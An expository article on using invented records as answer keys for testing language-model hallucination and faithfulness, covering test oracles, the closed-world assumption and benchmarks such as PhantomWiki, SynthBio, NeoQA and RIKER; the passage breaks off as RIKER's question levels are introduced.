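# Invented records as answer keys for testing hallucination and faithfulness, and their limits on real corpora

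## Why a hallucination test needs an answer key

People use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to summarise documents and answer questions about them. The models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the documents, which researchers call hallucination. To measure how often this happens, an evaluator has to judge whether each statement is true and supported by the documents. One method makes this easier by inventing the facts. The evaluator writes structured records about people, companies or events that do not exist, produces documents from the records, gives the documents to a model and compares the model's statements with the records. The records and the relations between them form a fact base. The answer key consists of the fact base and everything a program can compute from it.

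The single record below is enough to show how this works. The record and the person, town and employer in it are made up.

- Name: Ilse Marant
- Born: 4 May 1931, in Dorvik
- Occupation: land surveyor
- Employer: Harrow Canal Trust, 1955 to 1979
- Awards: none

If a model summarises a thousand real documents and each summary contains ten claims (a claim being the smallest statement that a judge can call supported, contradicted or undetermined), someone checking for unsupported claims must make ten thousand judgements, each of which means going back to the source document. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, trained their own annotators and put them through two pilot studies, then confined the work to 500 articles because the full test set was too large and human judgement too expensive. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination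 Detection Benchmarks*, by Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), one annotator labelled 900 answers to short questions and a second labelled 300 of them as a check. The two agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so people can evidently do the job consistently, but repeating it for every new version of a model is harder.

Evaluators therefore look for cheaper substitutes. A common one measures how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with that of a short reference answer. ROUGE-L, for instance, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Among the published benchmarks that Valjakka and colleagues review, one accepts an answer when its ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.3, while others set the threshold at 0.5. The same answer, with a score of 0.4, would count as correct in one benchmark and as a hallucination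 in another.

### Faithful or factual

Testing for hallucination is difficult partly because "correct" has two meanings. Faithfulness means that an output agrees with the source the model was given, and factuality means that it agrees with the world, whatever the source. In an example from *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where the games took place according to that document. "Paris" would be true but unfaithful to the document, so an evaluator testing whether the model reads its input properly should prefer "Mars", even though it is false.

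Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. In the summarisation research of 2020, it meant any passage that the input document did not support, even if the passage was true. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into a factuality type, where the text conflicts with world knowledge, and a faithfulness type. Many authors also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute.

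Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on the criterion, and Valjakka and colleagues show where two criteria disagree. Under their faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not entail. Under their factual-correctness criterion, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference or some specific claim (a date, a name, a number) is untrue. For the question "Who employed Ilse Marant?", with the reference answer "the Harrow Canal Trust", the Trust's name alone passes both criteria. A different employer fails both, as does "the Harrow Canal Trust, from 1955 to 1985", which has the wrong end date. The answer "the Harrow Canal Trust, from 1955 to 1979" has the right dates and passes the factual-correctness criterion, but it fails the faithfulness criterion because the reference contains no dates.

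Automated labellers that applied a standard close to strict faithfulness erred mostly by flagging answers that the human annotators had accepted. Many of these labellers were language models, and for most pairings of a judging model with an answering model, agreement with the humans improved when the judge's instructions asked for factual correctness. A simpler fix in the Marant case is to use the whole record as the reference instead of a three-word answer, so that the dates pass on either criterion.

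### The test oracle

Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. In a hallucination test, the oracle may be a program, a document or a person.

Their survey sorts the literature into four classes. A specified oracle judges the system against a formal specification. A derived oracle takes its standard from existing material, such as the program's documentation or an earlier version. An implicit oracle relies on general knowledge that certain behaviour, such as a crash, is nearly always a fault. When none of these works, a human has to judge. Each class has a rough counterpart for generated text. A summary that dates an event to 31 June fails an implicit oracle. The source document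 works as a derived oracle, and the annotators described above were human oracles.

An authored fact base belongs with the specified oracles, because its author formally states what is correct before the system runs, and a program can apply that statement. This classification is an inference, since Barr and colleagues were writing about software and do not consider invented biographies. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an undated essay, describes an even closer match called self-verifying data, where the tester embeds the right answer in the test data itself.

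Ordinary software often lacks the specification that a specified oracle needs. An author who invents the world avoids that problem but still has to relate an abstract specification to concrete output. For example, the sentence "She surveyed land for the Trust for twenty-four years" appears nowhere in Marant's record, so a checker has to work out from 1955 and 1979 that it is right. A checker that fails to do this raises a false alarm, the essay's term for rejecting correct behaviour, while one that accepts a fault makes a miss.

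Barr and colleagues express the same two mistakes as failures of completeness and soundness, both relative to a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. They note that nobody can know this oracle except in the most trivial cases. The facts of an invented world are such a case, because its author knows everything there is to know about Marant, but the English sentences that a model may write about her are not.

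### Reference worlds

Even a good oracle needs a specified source of truth to judge against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that most definitions of hallucination assume such a source without spelling it out, and they list what an evaluator has to state.

The first item is a reference world, *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*), where *S* is a set of possible states of the world, *H* is a set of possible interaction histories (instructions, earlier dialogue, logs), and *R* is a set of rules that determine which combinations are admissible. For Marant, the record fixes the state, and the history is an instruction such as "Summarise this notice". The rules should state that each period of employment has a single start and a single end. Otherwise, the record would not rule out a claim that she left the Trust in 1982, because she might have left twice.

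A view, *V*(*W*, *x*), is the part of the world *W* that is relevant to the input *x* and that the model can see. Suppose the model sees only a newspaper notice: "Ilse Marant, who joined the Harrow Canal Trust as a land surveyor in 1957, left it in 1979." The notice omits her birthplace and gives the wrong starting year.

The evaluator also needs a conflict policy, *P*, for sources that disagree. If the model also receives the Trust's staff register, and the register gives 1955, the policy might be that the register overrides newspapers. A policy is fair only if the model can apply it using the sources it receives. A policy that the record always overrides the sources would penalise a model that received only the notice and summarised it accurately. That penalty is reasonable in a test of factuality but wrong in a test of faithfulness.

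Finally, a truth function, *T*, takes the input and a claim and returns true, false or unknown, given the world and the policy. An output contains a hallucination if and only if *T* returns false for at least one of its claims. HalluWorld, a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, bases its tests on this definition.

Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for a wrong internal picture of the world, and to exclude cases where a model is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. Their formula, however, refers only to the claims in the output, a weakness that the wording of the definition rather obscures. If a model writes that Marant left in 1982, the claim is false whether the model misread the notice or guessed. An answer key of this kind can be used to count false statements, but finding their causes requires other evidence.

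### Closing the world

The value "unknown" creates a more serious gap for test design. In one of the same paper's worked examples, a model gives a population of two million for Freedonia, the fictional country of a Marx Brothers film. No source settles the matter, so the truth function returns "unknown" and the claim does not count as a hallucination. By the same reasoning, a model could write that Ilse Marant had two daughters, and that would not count as a hallucination either. Yet this is plainly fabrication, since the model gives a specific answer where the source has none, and a hallucination test ought to catch it.

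Database theory supplies the missing rule, the closed-world assumption: whatever the records do not state or imply is false. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, starts from an airline's list of flights. If the list has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight does not connect them, although this does not follow in ordinary logic. In another of his examples there are four teachers, *a* to *d*, and the database states that *a* teaches students A and B, *b* teaches B, and *c* teaches C. Under ordinary logic, a query for the teachers who do not teach B returns nobody, because the database contains no negative statements from which to prove that a teacher does not teach a student. The intuitive answer is *c* and *d*. To obtain it, Reiter adds to the database the negation of every basic fact that the database cannot prove.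 The alternative is to write down all the negative facts, of which this example has eight.

| Claim about Marant | Notice shown to the model | Record, open world | Record, closed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a land surveyor | supports it | true | true |
| She joined the Trust in 1957 | supports it | false | false |
| She was born in Dorvik | silent | true | true |
| She left the Trust in 1982 | contradicts it | false | false |
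| She won a surveying medal | silent | false | false |
| She had two daughters | silent | unknown | false |

The assumption changes only the last verdict. The claim about the medal is false with or without it, because the author wrote "awards: none". The claim about the daughters is slightly awkward because Reiter's rule covers the kinds of fact that a database deals with, and Marant's record has no entry for children. An author can add such an entry or declare that the rule covers everything the records leave out.

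Treating every statement that can't be proved as false can also contradict the record. If a record stated that Marant worked "in the Dorvik office or the Harrow office", a program could prove neither alternative and would take both to be false. Reiter showed that this does not happen in consistent databases made up of plain facts and if-then rules with a single conclusion. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) lists two companion assumptions, that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist and that different names refer to different individuals. Without them, a question about how many surveyors the Trust employed in 1960 has no definite answer.

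All this assumes what Reiter calls "total knowledge about the domain being represented". Whoever invents a record has that knowledge because they decide what the domain contains. If Marant's record mentions no daughters, she has none. For a real surveyor, the missing entry shows only that nobody wrote any daughters down, and real records are incomplete in this way. Liu and colleagues concede that open-domain questions have no single complete reference world. They recommend a bounded and versioned substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and accept that the test then measures consistency with the snapshot rather than truth.

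### Judging against the training data

Bang and colleagues would disagree in part, because they consider comparison with the world a test of factuality, not hallucination. Factuality requires an oracle external to the model, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. They define hallucination as inconsistency with either the training corpus or the input, so its oracle can be defined relative to the model itself. They describe a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which, when asked about the latest Summer Olympics, answers with the Tokyo games of 2021. By December 2024 that answer was false, but it still matched the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. The distinction matters to them in practice because the remedies differ. Declining to answer when uncertain reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its information, whereas access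 to retrieved documents can supply the missing facts.

The distinction is sensible, but it is not clear that it makes the oracle easier to obtain. Training corpora are enormous and vary from model to model, and outsiders can seldom inspect them. Bang and colleagues have to work around this. For questions that a model should be able to answer, they use Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models have trained on it. For questions that it should decline, they ask about things that do not exist, as in their example of a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse.

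Invented entities are the only ones for which an outsider can say with some confidence what the training corpus contains, because it should contain nothing about them. No model has trained on text about Ilse Marant, so anything correct in a model's output about her comes from the documents it was given or from a lucky guess. This holds only as long as no real person shares her name and nobody publishes the records where a later model might train on them.

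## Writing the invented records and the documents made from them

Writing one record like Ilse Marant's by hand takes a minute, but writing the hundreds or thousands of mutually consistent records that a usable test needs is much harder. Authors therefore generate them with programs. The program first chooses the attributes that every record will have, then fills pools of names and values, draws relations between people and organisations, enforces consistency and notes which optional fields are empty. Only then does it produce documents. If it wrote the documents first and extracted the records from them, people would have to check the extraction, which is the work that inventing the facts should avoid.

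*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole sequence. It generates a community of fictional people and a short article about each person, in the style of fan wikis about films and video games. The user chooses the size of the community and can generate a new one for every evaluation. Generating a hundred people takes about a second on ordinary processors, and a million takes just under four hours, most of it spent generating the questions.

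### People, relations and dates

PhantomWiki first generates families by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or a child, within limits on the depth of the tree and the number of children, until the community reaches the requested size. It chooses first names by gender and surnames by family, from pools that allow 15 million full names. It then makes each pair of people friends with the same fixed probability, which produces an Erdős–Rényi graph. It assigns dates of birth that fit the family tree, so that no child is older than its parents. Finally, it gives each person a job from a list of over 300 and a hobby from a list of over 600, with every entry equally likely.

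Choosing values with equal probability keeps lucky guesses rare, so a model that has read nothing has about one chance in 300 of naming a person's job. Language models choose much less evenly when they make up the values themselves. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) needed a thousand fictional actors and directors to test whether researchers can make a model forget particular facts. They note in *FAME* that a model inventing Italians tends to call them Maria or Giuseppe and have them born in Rome or Milan. If half the invented Italians in a test came from Rome, a model could answer half the questions about their birthplaces without opening a document. To avoid this, Savelli and colleagues took names from a software library, birthplaces from lists of cities, and telephone numbers and addresses from random number generators. The model only had to write a biography around these values.

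How consistent invented records are depends on the rules their author writes. One of the example communities that Gong and colleagues print includes Dino Beltran, an associate professor born in the year 958, and his daughter Barabara, a broadcast engineer born in 989. The dates are plausible for a father and daughter, but broadcasting did not exist in their lifetimes. The friendships don't take account of age. Dino's only friend is his wife's great-grandfather, Alvaro Smock, whose son was born almost sixty years before Dino. These oddities don't damage the answer key, because every question about Dino still has a definite answer. However, common sense will help a model fill gaps less than it would in a real archive.

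Marant must be born before she starts work, she must start before she leaves, and the Harrow Canal Trust must exist throughout her employment. Her record satisfies the first two rules, since she joins at about 24 and leaves at about 48. But if the author also writes a record for the Trust and gives it a founding date of 1961, she will have joined before it existed, even though each record is consistent by itself. A program therefore has to check such rules across records as well as within them.

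### Recording what is missing

In Marant's record, the author wrote "awards: none" instead of leaving the field blank. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes a test called RIKER that records absences in the same way. Its documents are invented leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, and its database lists both the clauses each lease has and the ones it lacks. If a lease has no pet clause, the database records this before the program writes the lease, so it is already established that a question about the pet deposit has no figure for an answer.

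PhantomWiki handles absences with the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not stated as false. A person without friends has an article with an empty "Friends" heading, and people at the top of a family tree have no parents. Gong and colleagues include worked examples in the instructions to show models how to reason about the articles, and one example ends with the conclusion that Ricardo Hackworth "has no mother". That follows from the assumption, but a reader of ordinary biographies would conclude only that the article doesn't mention her.

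The author must therefore also decide whether the document should mention the absence. If Marant's obituary states that she never received an award, "none" is a faithful answer. If the obituary leaves out awards, "none" is correct according to the record, but a careful reader can only report that the obituary doesn't mention any. An author who wants "none" to be the faithful answer should either state the absence in the text or tell the model that the documents are complete.

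### How many worlds there are

Publishing a test risks having later models train on it. PhantomWiki's defence is the number of communities it can generate. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair either are friends or are not, so there are

2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

possible friendship graphs. For a community of 50 people, that is 2 to the power of 1,225, or about 10^369. Each person can also have any of 300 × 600 = 180,000 combinations of job and hobby, which multiplies the total by about 10^263. Gong and colleagues give looser growth rates, 2^(*n*²) for the friendships and *c*^*n* for the facts, where *c* is the number of choices for each person.

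These totals somewhat overstate the variety, because the program would almost never draw most of the graphs. In a community where people have three friends on average, nearly all pairs are strangers. Using the entropy of the draw to weight the graphs by their probability reduces the effective number to about 10^122, which is still far more than anyone could generate or memorise.

If someone publishes a community and a model trains on it, the model may learn that Dino Beltran is an associate professor. Memorising that answer will not help in the next evaluation, which uses different people with different jobs, and the chance that the program draws the same community twice is negligible. However, the communities share the wording of the templates, the list of jobs and the way the articles express kinship. A model trained on many old communities might well read new ones more easily, and would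 then score better without being any better at reading other documents. Increasing the number of possible worlds would not remove that advantage. Roig similarly concedes that a generator with too little variety in its templates and pools gives little or no protection. Gong and colleagues left it to future work to test their claim of resistance by experiment, so the claim rests on the argument that there are too many possible worlds for one to be repeated.

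### Keeping documents in one world

The records must exist before any document because documents written independently contradict one another. Roig illustrates this with staff evaluations. Suppose a program writes a hundred evaluations, drawing the department for each from a list of ten and the manager from a pool of fifty. About ten evaluations will concern the surveying department, and any two of those have only a one in fifty chance of naming the same manager. The question "Who manages the surveyors?" then has nearly as many answers as there are surveying evaluations. The same name may also turn up in two departments, or as a manager in one document and a junior employee in another.

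RIKER prevents this with what Roig calls Global Entity Pools. The program first fills pools of people, companies and properties that all types of document share. It then draws relations between the members and saves these relations in the database. A pool of sales agents, for example, supplies the agent who closes a lease, the agent who files a field report and the employee whom a manager evaluates. When the program writes a field report about a particular lease, it looks up the agent who closed that lease instead of drawing a new one. The stored relations keep the documents from disagreeing about who did what. A shared pool alone would guarantee only that the documents mention the same set of people.

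The staff register and the obituary should both take the year Marant joined, 1955, from her record. The newspaper notice in the earlier example gives 1957, but this does no harm because its author introduced the mistake deliberately and knows where it is. An accidental 1957 would look the same to a model, but the answer key would not list it.

Changing a few facts in real documents is hard to do consistently, though it would save inventing a world. Gong and colleagues give the example of Mozart. If an evaluator moves his birth to 2025, Beethoven's article also has to change, because the two can no longer have met in 1787. So does any other article that mentions one of Mozart's pupils, patrons or first performances. Nobody has a complete list of these dependencies, which are scattered across documents that many people wrote for other purposes. Someone who invents a world can find all of them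 in its records. Mozart is also a poor subject because, unlike Marant, he already appears in models' training data.

### Templates

The safest way to turn a record into text is to insert its values into sentence templates. A PhantomWiki article consists of statements such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching" and averages about 160 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Barring a programming error, every sentence matches the record. Gong and colleagues also tried writing the articles with a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, but found factual errors and went back to templates. They don't report how many errors there were.

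The drawback is that the prose is unnatural. Barabara Beltran's article names her siblings, then names the same two people as her sisters in the next sentence. Every article also uses the same words for the same relation, so a model can often find the right sentence by matching it to the wording of the question. This is harder with real documents. A newspaper might write that Marant "spent her working life on the canals", and a reader would have to connect that phrase with her employment at the Trust.

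RIKER's templates come in formal, semi-formal and casual styles, and its program varies the order of the sections, the optional clauses and the standard passages. The variety is limited to what the templates' author thought of, but every version takes its names, dates and amounts from the database. Partly for this reason, and partly because of the bias discussed at the end of this section, Roig doesn't use a language model to write the documents.

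### Model drafts revised by people

People can correct a model's prose, which allows more natural text but takes more of their time. Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021) tried this in *SynthBio* to make a cleaner test set for WikiBio, a collection of about 728,000 real Wikipedia biographies and their accompanying tables of facts. WikiBio's biographies often contain facts that the tables lack, and vice versa, so a system that writes a perfectly faithful biography from the table can score poorly because its text doesn't resemble the original.

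For SynthBio, a program created 350 records for each of eight occupations, including rare ones such as spy and mountaineer, and set each person's occupation, gender, nationality and date of birth. A language model then added the remaining attributes two or three at a time, and was given its earlier answers each time. Reviewers checked that each person could have existed. They did not allow a death before birth, for example, or a saxophonist before the instrument's invention in the 1840s. They accepted invented names of people and places, but not invented kinds of musical instrument. The reviewers edited 44 per cent of the attribute lists and left 2,736 for the next stage.

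A second model wrote three biographies from each list, making 8,208 drafts, and reviewers revised these under a stricter rule that a biography may contain only what a reader can infer from the attribute list. They deleted anything else, corrected small inaccuracies, added recorded facts that the draft had omitted, and removed repetitive wording and stray formatting. About 43 per cent of the drafts were beyond repair. Reviewers had edited all but 137 of the remaining 4,692, which describe 2,249 people. At an average of 239 seconds per biography, reviewing all the drafts would have taken about 545 hours, so it would be misleading to call the method automatic.

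The effort improved the match between records and text. A separate group of raters compared samples from the two collections and found that the SynthBio biographies mentioned 86 per cent of the listed attributes, against 44 per cent for WikiBio. Average faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 3.75 for SynthBio and 2.5 for WikiBio. The raters judged 97 per cent of the biographies in each collection fluent.

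However, a faithfulness score of 3.75 doesn't quite justify using the records as an answer key. The top mark requires only that "nearly every" piece of information in the biography appears in the list, so a text with one wrong date can still receive it. Yuan and colleagues print four examples, and in two of them the biography contradicts the list. The philosopher Mari Rami was born in 1901 in the list and 1931 in the biography. The novelist Tacettin Güntekin won a prize in 1983 in the list and 1963 in the biography. He died in 1972, so a reviewer may have noticed the problem with the 1983 date and corrected only the biography. A model that faithfully repeated "1963" would be marked wrong under the key. Two errors are concerning, although the four lists have only 76 attributes in total, far too few for a reliable error rate.

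Other oddities survived the revision. Biographies still switched pronouns, especially for non-binary people, even though the reviewers had instructions to correct this. Western institutions and awards were too common, and 5.1 per cent of the people had a doctorate, compared with about 2 per cent of Americans. Having too many doctorates makes the collection less realistic but doesn't make any answer wrong. Switched pronouns are more serious because they can make it unclear whom a sentence is about.

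### News written and checked by a model

In *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used further passes by a model instead of human revisers. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional timelines of ten news events each, along with 1,800 articles and a set of questions about the events. In one timeline, food blogger Selvia Renek exposes unethical practices in the supply chain of a company called Amber Glaze Delights. Later events include an audit, a public forum and a new certification programme.

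GPT-4o first writes an outline of an event and expands it to 20 to 30 sentences, each with a distinct piece of information. It checks the outline against earlier events, invents names and creates or updates an entry for every person and organisation involved. A program looks up each new name in Wikipedia and has GPT-4o replace any that match. To continue the story, GPT-4o proposes several next events that cannot all happen, and the program picks one at random. Without this step, the model might retell a real scandal with the names changed, and other models could then answer from memory. The outline sentences serve as the fact base, but they are prose, so a program can't compute with them as it could with Marant's dates.

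The articles have four editorial styles: progressive, conservative, objective and sensational. For each article, GPT-4o selects some of the outline sentences and writes a story meant to convey only those. It then revises the story in two passes, one to remove statements that the selected sentences don't support and one to add anything from those sentences that is missing. The results average 356 tokens and read like news, with headlines and slants that a template wouldn't produce.

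Glockner and colleagues then checked the result by running a separate model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, on every outline sentence and article. The model classified 98.1 per cent of the sentences that an article should convey as present. Of the sentences that an article should leave out, it classified 92.2 per cent as absent and 0.5 per cent as present, and gave no usable result for the rest. They also discarded 1,122 (42.5 per cent) of the 2,639 answerable questions that GPT-4o had written. GPT-4o could not answer 926 of these from the sentences it had based them on, and the other 196 revealed information that should have come from the articles.

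Finally, people answered a sample of 350 questions, with three annotators for each. The majority agreed with the answer key on 94 per cent, but the annotators agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52). The difficulty depended on the type of question:

- Multi-hop questions require two facts that share a person or organisation. One asks what the author of an investigative piece with a certain hashtag questioned about the certification programme, so the reader must first work out that the author is Renek. The majority agreed with the key on all 100.
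- Time-span questions ask how much time passed between two events. Agreement was 98 per cent.
- False-premise questions contradict the articles, for instance by asking what Renek questioned about the programme's cost when she had questioned something else. Agreement was 93 per cent.
- Uncertain-specificity questions ask for a detail that the articles don't settle. Agreement was 87 per cent.

The last two types of question have no answer, so models should choose "unanswerable", one of seven options. Glockner and colleagues score models by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on answerable questions, *a*, and on unanswerable ones, *u*, which is 2*au*/(*a* + *u*). A model that always answers, or always declines, scores zero. The best of seven small models, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, scored 53.2, where random choice would give 14.3. It answered 79.4 per cent of the answerable multi-hop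 questions correctly but marked only 26.7 per cent of the uncertain-specificity questions as unanswerable. Errors in the key can't account for that low figure, since the human majority agreed with the key on 87 per cent of questions of this type. The models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

A controlled fact base let Glockner and colleagues remove every article that connected Renek with the hashtag while keeping the articles about her criticism of the programme. The answer was still there, but nothing linked it to the person in the question. When models got such questions wrong, 70 to 91 per cent of their errors were giving the original answer as if nothing were missing. In a real news archive, an evaluator could hardly be sure that no other article supplied the link, or that the model hadn't learned it in training.

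Across the three methods, the language becomes more natural but less certain to be correct. Templates produce text that is correct by construction but stiff. People who revise drafts produce fluent biographies with occasional wrong dates. NeoQA has the most varied prose, but its correctness is known only through measured percentages, and a model did much of the measuring.

### What small errors do to the best possible score

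Even a low error rate in the documents can matter when questions combine several facts. Let *e* be the probability that a document misstates a recorded fact, and let a question need *k* facts. A perfectly faithful reader repeats whatever the documents state, so it agrees with the answer key only if all *k* facts came through intact. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is about

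(1 − *e*)^*k*

With *e* = 0.02 and *k* = 5, (1 − *e*)^*k* is 0.98^5, or about 0.90, so a reader that makes no mistakes still loses about a tenth of the marks.

| Share of facts misstated | 1 fact | 2 facts | 5 facts | 10 facts | 20 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The decline from left to right looks like that of a model that struggles with longer chains of reasoning, so an evaluator who didn't know *e* might blame the model for mistakes in the documents. PhantomWiki's questions can chain more than a dozen facts, so templates were a sensible choice even though the text they produce reads badly.

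The formula is approximate. Errors may cluster, and if all five facts come from a single document that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the ceiling is 0.98 instead of 0.90. When a fact appears in several documents, the reader may notice a discrepancy but still has to decide which version to believe. Occasionally a wrong fact still leads to the right answer. If Marant's obituary misstates her starting year as 1956, the answer to "Did she work for the Trust in the 1960s?" doesn't change.

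NeoQA gives a rough measurement of *e*. If its articles fail to convey 1.9 per cent of the selected sentences, a question that needs two of them has a ceiling of about 0.96. The true ceiling is probably higher, because the checking model makes mistakes and because Glockner and colleagues left out articles that it flagged when they paired articles with questions. Some of the failures will also be omissions, which lead a faithful reader to decline to answer rather than repeat an error. For SynthBio, an evaluator would have to estimate *e* by comparing a sample of biographies with their lists, attribute by attribute. This is worth doing for any model-written corpus, and a few hundred comparisons would show whether the rate is nearer to 0.5 or 5 per cent.

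### When a model takes a test that a similar model wrote

A model-written test may also be easier for the model that wrote it, or for closely related models, and comparing the records with the documents won't reveal this. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, a sample of their questions with four options each but no articles. Because everything in the questions was fictional, it should have got about 25 per cent right by guessing. It scored 24.4 per cent on time-span questions but 53.6 per cent on multi-hop questions.

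They looked through the questions that GPT-4 Turbo had answered correctly and found no obvious clues. They hypothesise that the two models assign similar probabilities to sequences of words, so the option GPT-4o wrote as the truth also looks the most probable to GPT-4 Turbo. Common sense might explain part of the result, since GPT-4 Turbo also beat chance on real news quizzes about events after its training. In a story about an ethical certification programme, for example, some outcomes are more likely than others. The failure on time-span questions fits both explanations, because neither stylistic habits nor common sense would reveal how many days passed between two invented events. Testing a model from an unrelated developer on the same questions, without the articles, would help to separate the two explanations.

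Despite the similarity, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 42.4 overall on a sample of 499 questions when given the articles, below the best Qwen model. It answered 88 per cent of the answerable multi-hop questions but declined only 15 per cent of the false-premise ones. A model that rates the expected answer as plausible from the start may also be less likely to decline when the evidence for it is missing, although this experiment can't establish that.

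The filter that removed the defective questions may add to the bias. Every answerable question that remains is one that GPT-4o answered from sentences it had written. GPT-4o would therefore have an advantage if tested on them, and a better model would get no credit for any discarded questions it could have answered. Roig cites earlier research which found that small models favour data they have generated themselves and that large ones do not. The result for GPT-4 Turbo is a reason to be cautious about the finding on large models, although GPT-4 Turbo is only related to GPT-4o, the model that wrote the sentences.

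Templates remove most of this problem, since no model writes anything. Savelli and colleagues have a program choose the facts and a model write the sentences, so the model's tendencies affect the answers much less than the style. When a model writes everything, an evaluator can at least choose one unrelated to the systems being tested and ask each system every question once without the documents. If a system correctly picks Marant's employer from four options without the documents, and does as well on most of the other questions, the options are revealing the answers.

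## Questions whose answers are computed from the records

An evaluator who has the records and the documents still needs questions with correct answers. A program can write each question both in English for the model and as a database query. Running the query on the records gives the correct answer, so nobody has to read the documents to find it.

### From template to answer set

PhantomWiki, the generator of fictional communities, builds its questions with a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols with words or with further symbols. In slightly simplified form, the rules are:

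- *question* → Who is *person*? | What is the *attribute* of *person*? | How many *relations* does *person* have?
- *person* → *name* | the *relation* of *person* | the person whose *attribute* is *value*

The vertical bars separate alternatives. The second rule can use itself, so questions can nest, as in "How many friends does the brother of the person whose hobby is birdwatching have?" The full grammar also excludes trivial questions such as "Who is David?" At the nesting depth Gong and colleagues chose, the grammar produces 50 templates, the longest of which chain eight relations. The program fills each template ten times, for 500 questions per community.

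Whenever the grammar adds a phrase to the question, the program adds the matching condition to a query in Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction. One of Gong and colleagues' example questions illustrates this.

1. The grammar produces the template "Who is the *relation* of the person whose *attribute* is *value*?", along with a query template that has the same gaps.
2. The program fills the gaps with "great-granddaughter", "hobby" and "biology". The query is then roughly `hobby(X, "biology"), great_granddaughter(X, Y)`, which asks for every Y that satisfies both conditions.
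3. Prolog finds one person whose hobby is biology, Alvaro Smock. The records don't list great-granddaughters, so it applies a rule that defines one as the daughter of a child of a child.
4. Alvaro's children are Eli and Gene. Eli has no children. Gene has a son, Williams, whose daughters are Shelli Beltran and Stacia Toombs.
5. The answer set is Shelli Beltran and Stacia Toombs.

Prolog returns every answer that follows from the records, so the key is complete as well as correct. The question "Who is the great-granddaughter" has two answers despite its singular wording, and a model has to find both. The rules also define the kinship terms. An uncle, for instance, is a parent's brother, so a model that includes an aunt's husband loses marks.

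The same rules can be used to measure how hard a question is, independently of how well any model does. PhantomWiki's articles mention only immediate family, so finding a nephew takes two steps (a sibling, then the sibling's son), a great-granddaughter takes three, and a second cousin takes five. Gong and colleagues add up the steps in each question and report scores by the total.

They score answers by F1, which gives partial credit for incomplete lists. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are right and *r* is the share of the right answers that the model gives, then

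F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*)

A model that names only Shelli Beltran has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, for an F1 of 0.67. A model that names both women and adds Eli Smock has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.80. The score for a community is the average over all its questions.

### Longer chains and larger communities

Gong and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025, using several ways of giving them the articles. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o, as percentages, were:

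| How GPT-4o received the articles | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles in the prompt | 27.2 | 16.8 | too long |
| All articles, plus worked examples of step-by-step reasoning | 50.7 | 41.0 | too long |
| Four articles, retrieved once by similarity to the question | 20.5 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| The model looks up articles as it reasons | 38.7 | 37.4 | 36.9 |

Most of the GPT-4o figures come from a single community of each size, to save money, while the other models' figures come from three. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model trained to reason at length, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on communities of 50 people with the worked examples (52.4) but dropped to 19.7 on communities of 500.

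Scores fell steeply as the number of steps increased, which the averages don't show. On the easiest questions, models that had all the articles or could look them up scored nearly perfectly. With all the articles in the prompt, scores approached zero at around fifteen steps. With only the four retrieved articles, scores were near zero at five steps.

The question about Alvaro Smock shows why retrieving once works so badly. Answering it takes four articles, those of Alvaro, Eli, Gene and Williams, which is as many as the retriever fetches. But the question mentions only biology and a great-granddaughter, so nothing in it leads the retriever to Gene or Williams. A model that can look up articles as it goes reads Alvaro's first and finds the next names there, which also explains why its scores hardly depend on the community's size.

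The scores are out of date, but the method is still useful. The records determine both the length of the reasoning chain and the size of the corpus, so an evaluator can vary them separately. With real documents, it would be hard to lengthen the reasoning without also changing the subject, the vocabulary or the amount of text.

### RIKER's twelve levels

PhantomWiki's questions nearly always have an answer somewhere in the articles. RIKER, the test based on invented leases, field reports and staff evaluations, also asks about things its documents don't contain. Its author, Roig, works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses and so has a commercial interest in such tests. The models in the study, however, come from other companies.

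RIKER has twelve levels of question. The examples below apply them to Ilse Marant and to an imaginary wider set of records for the Harrow Canal Trust.

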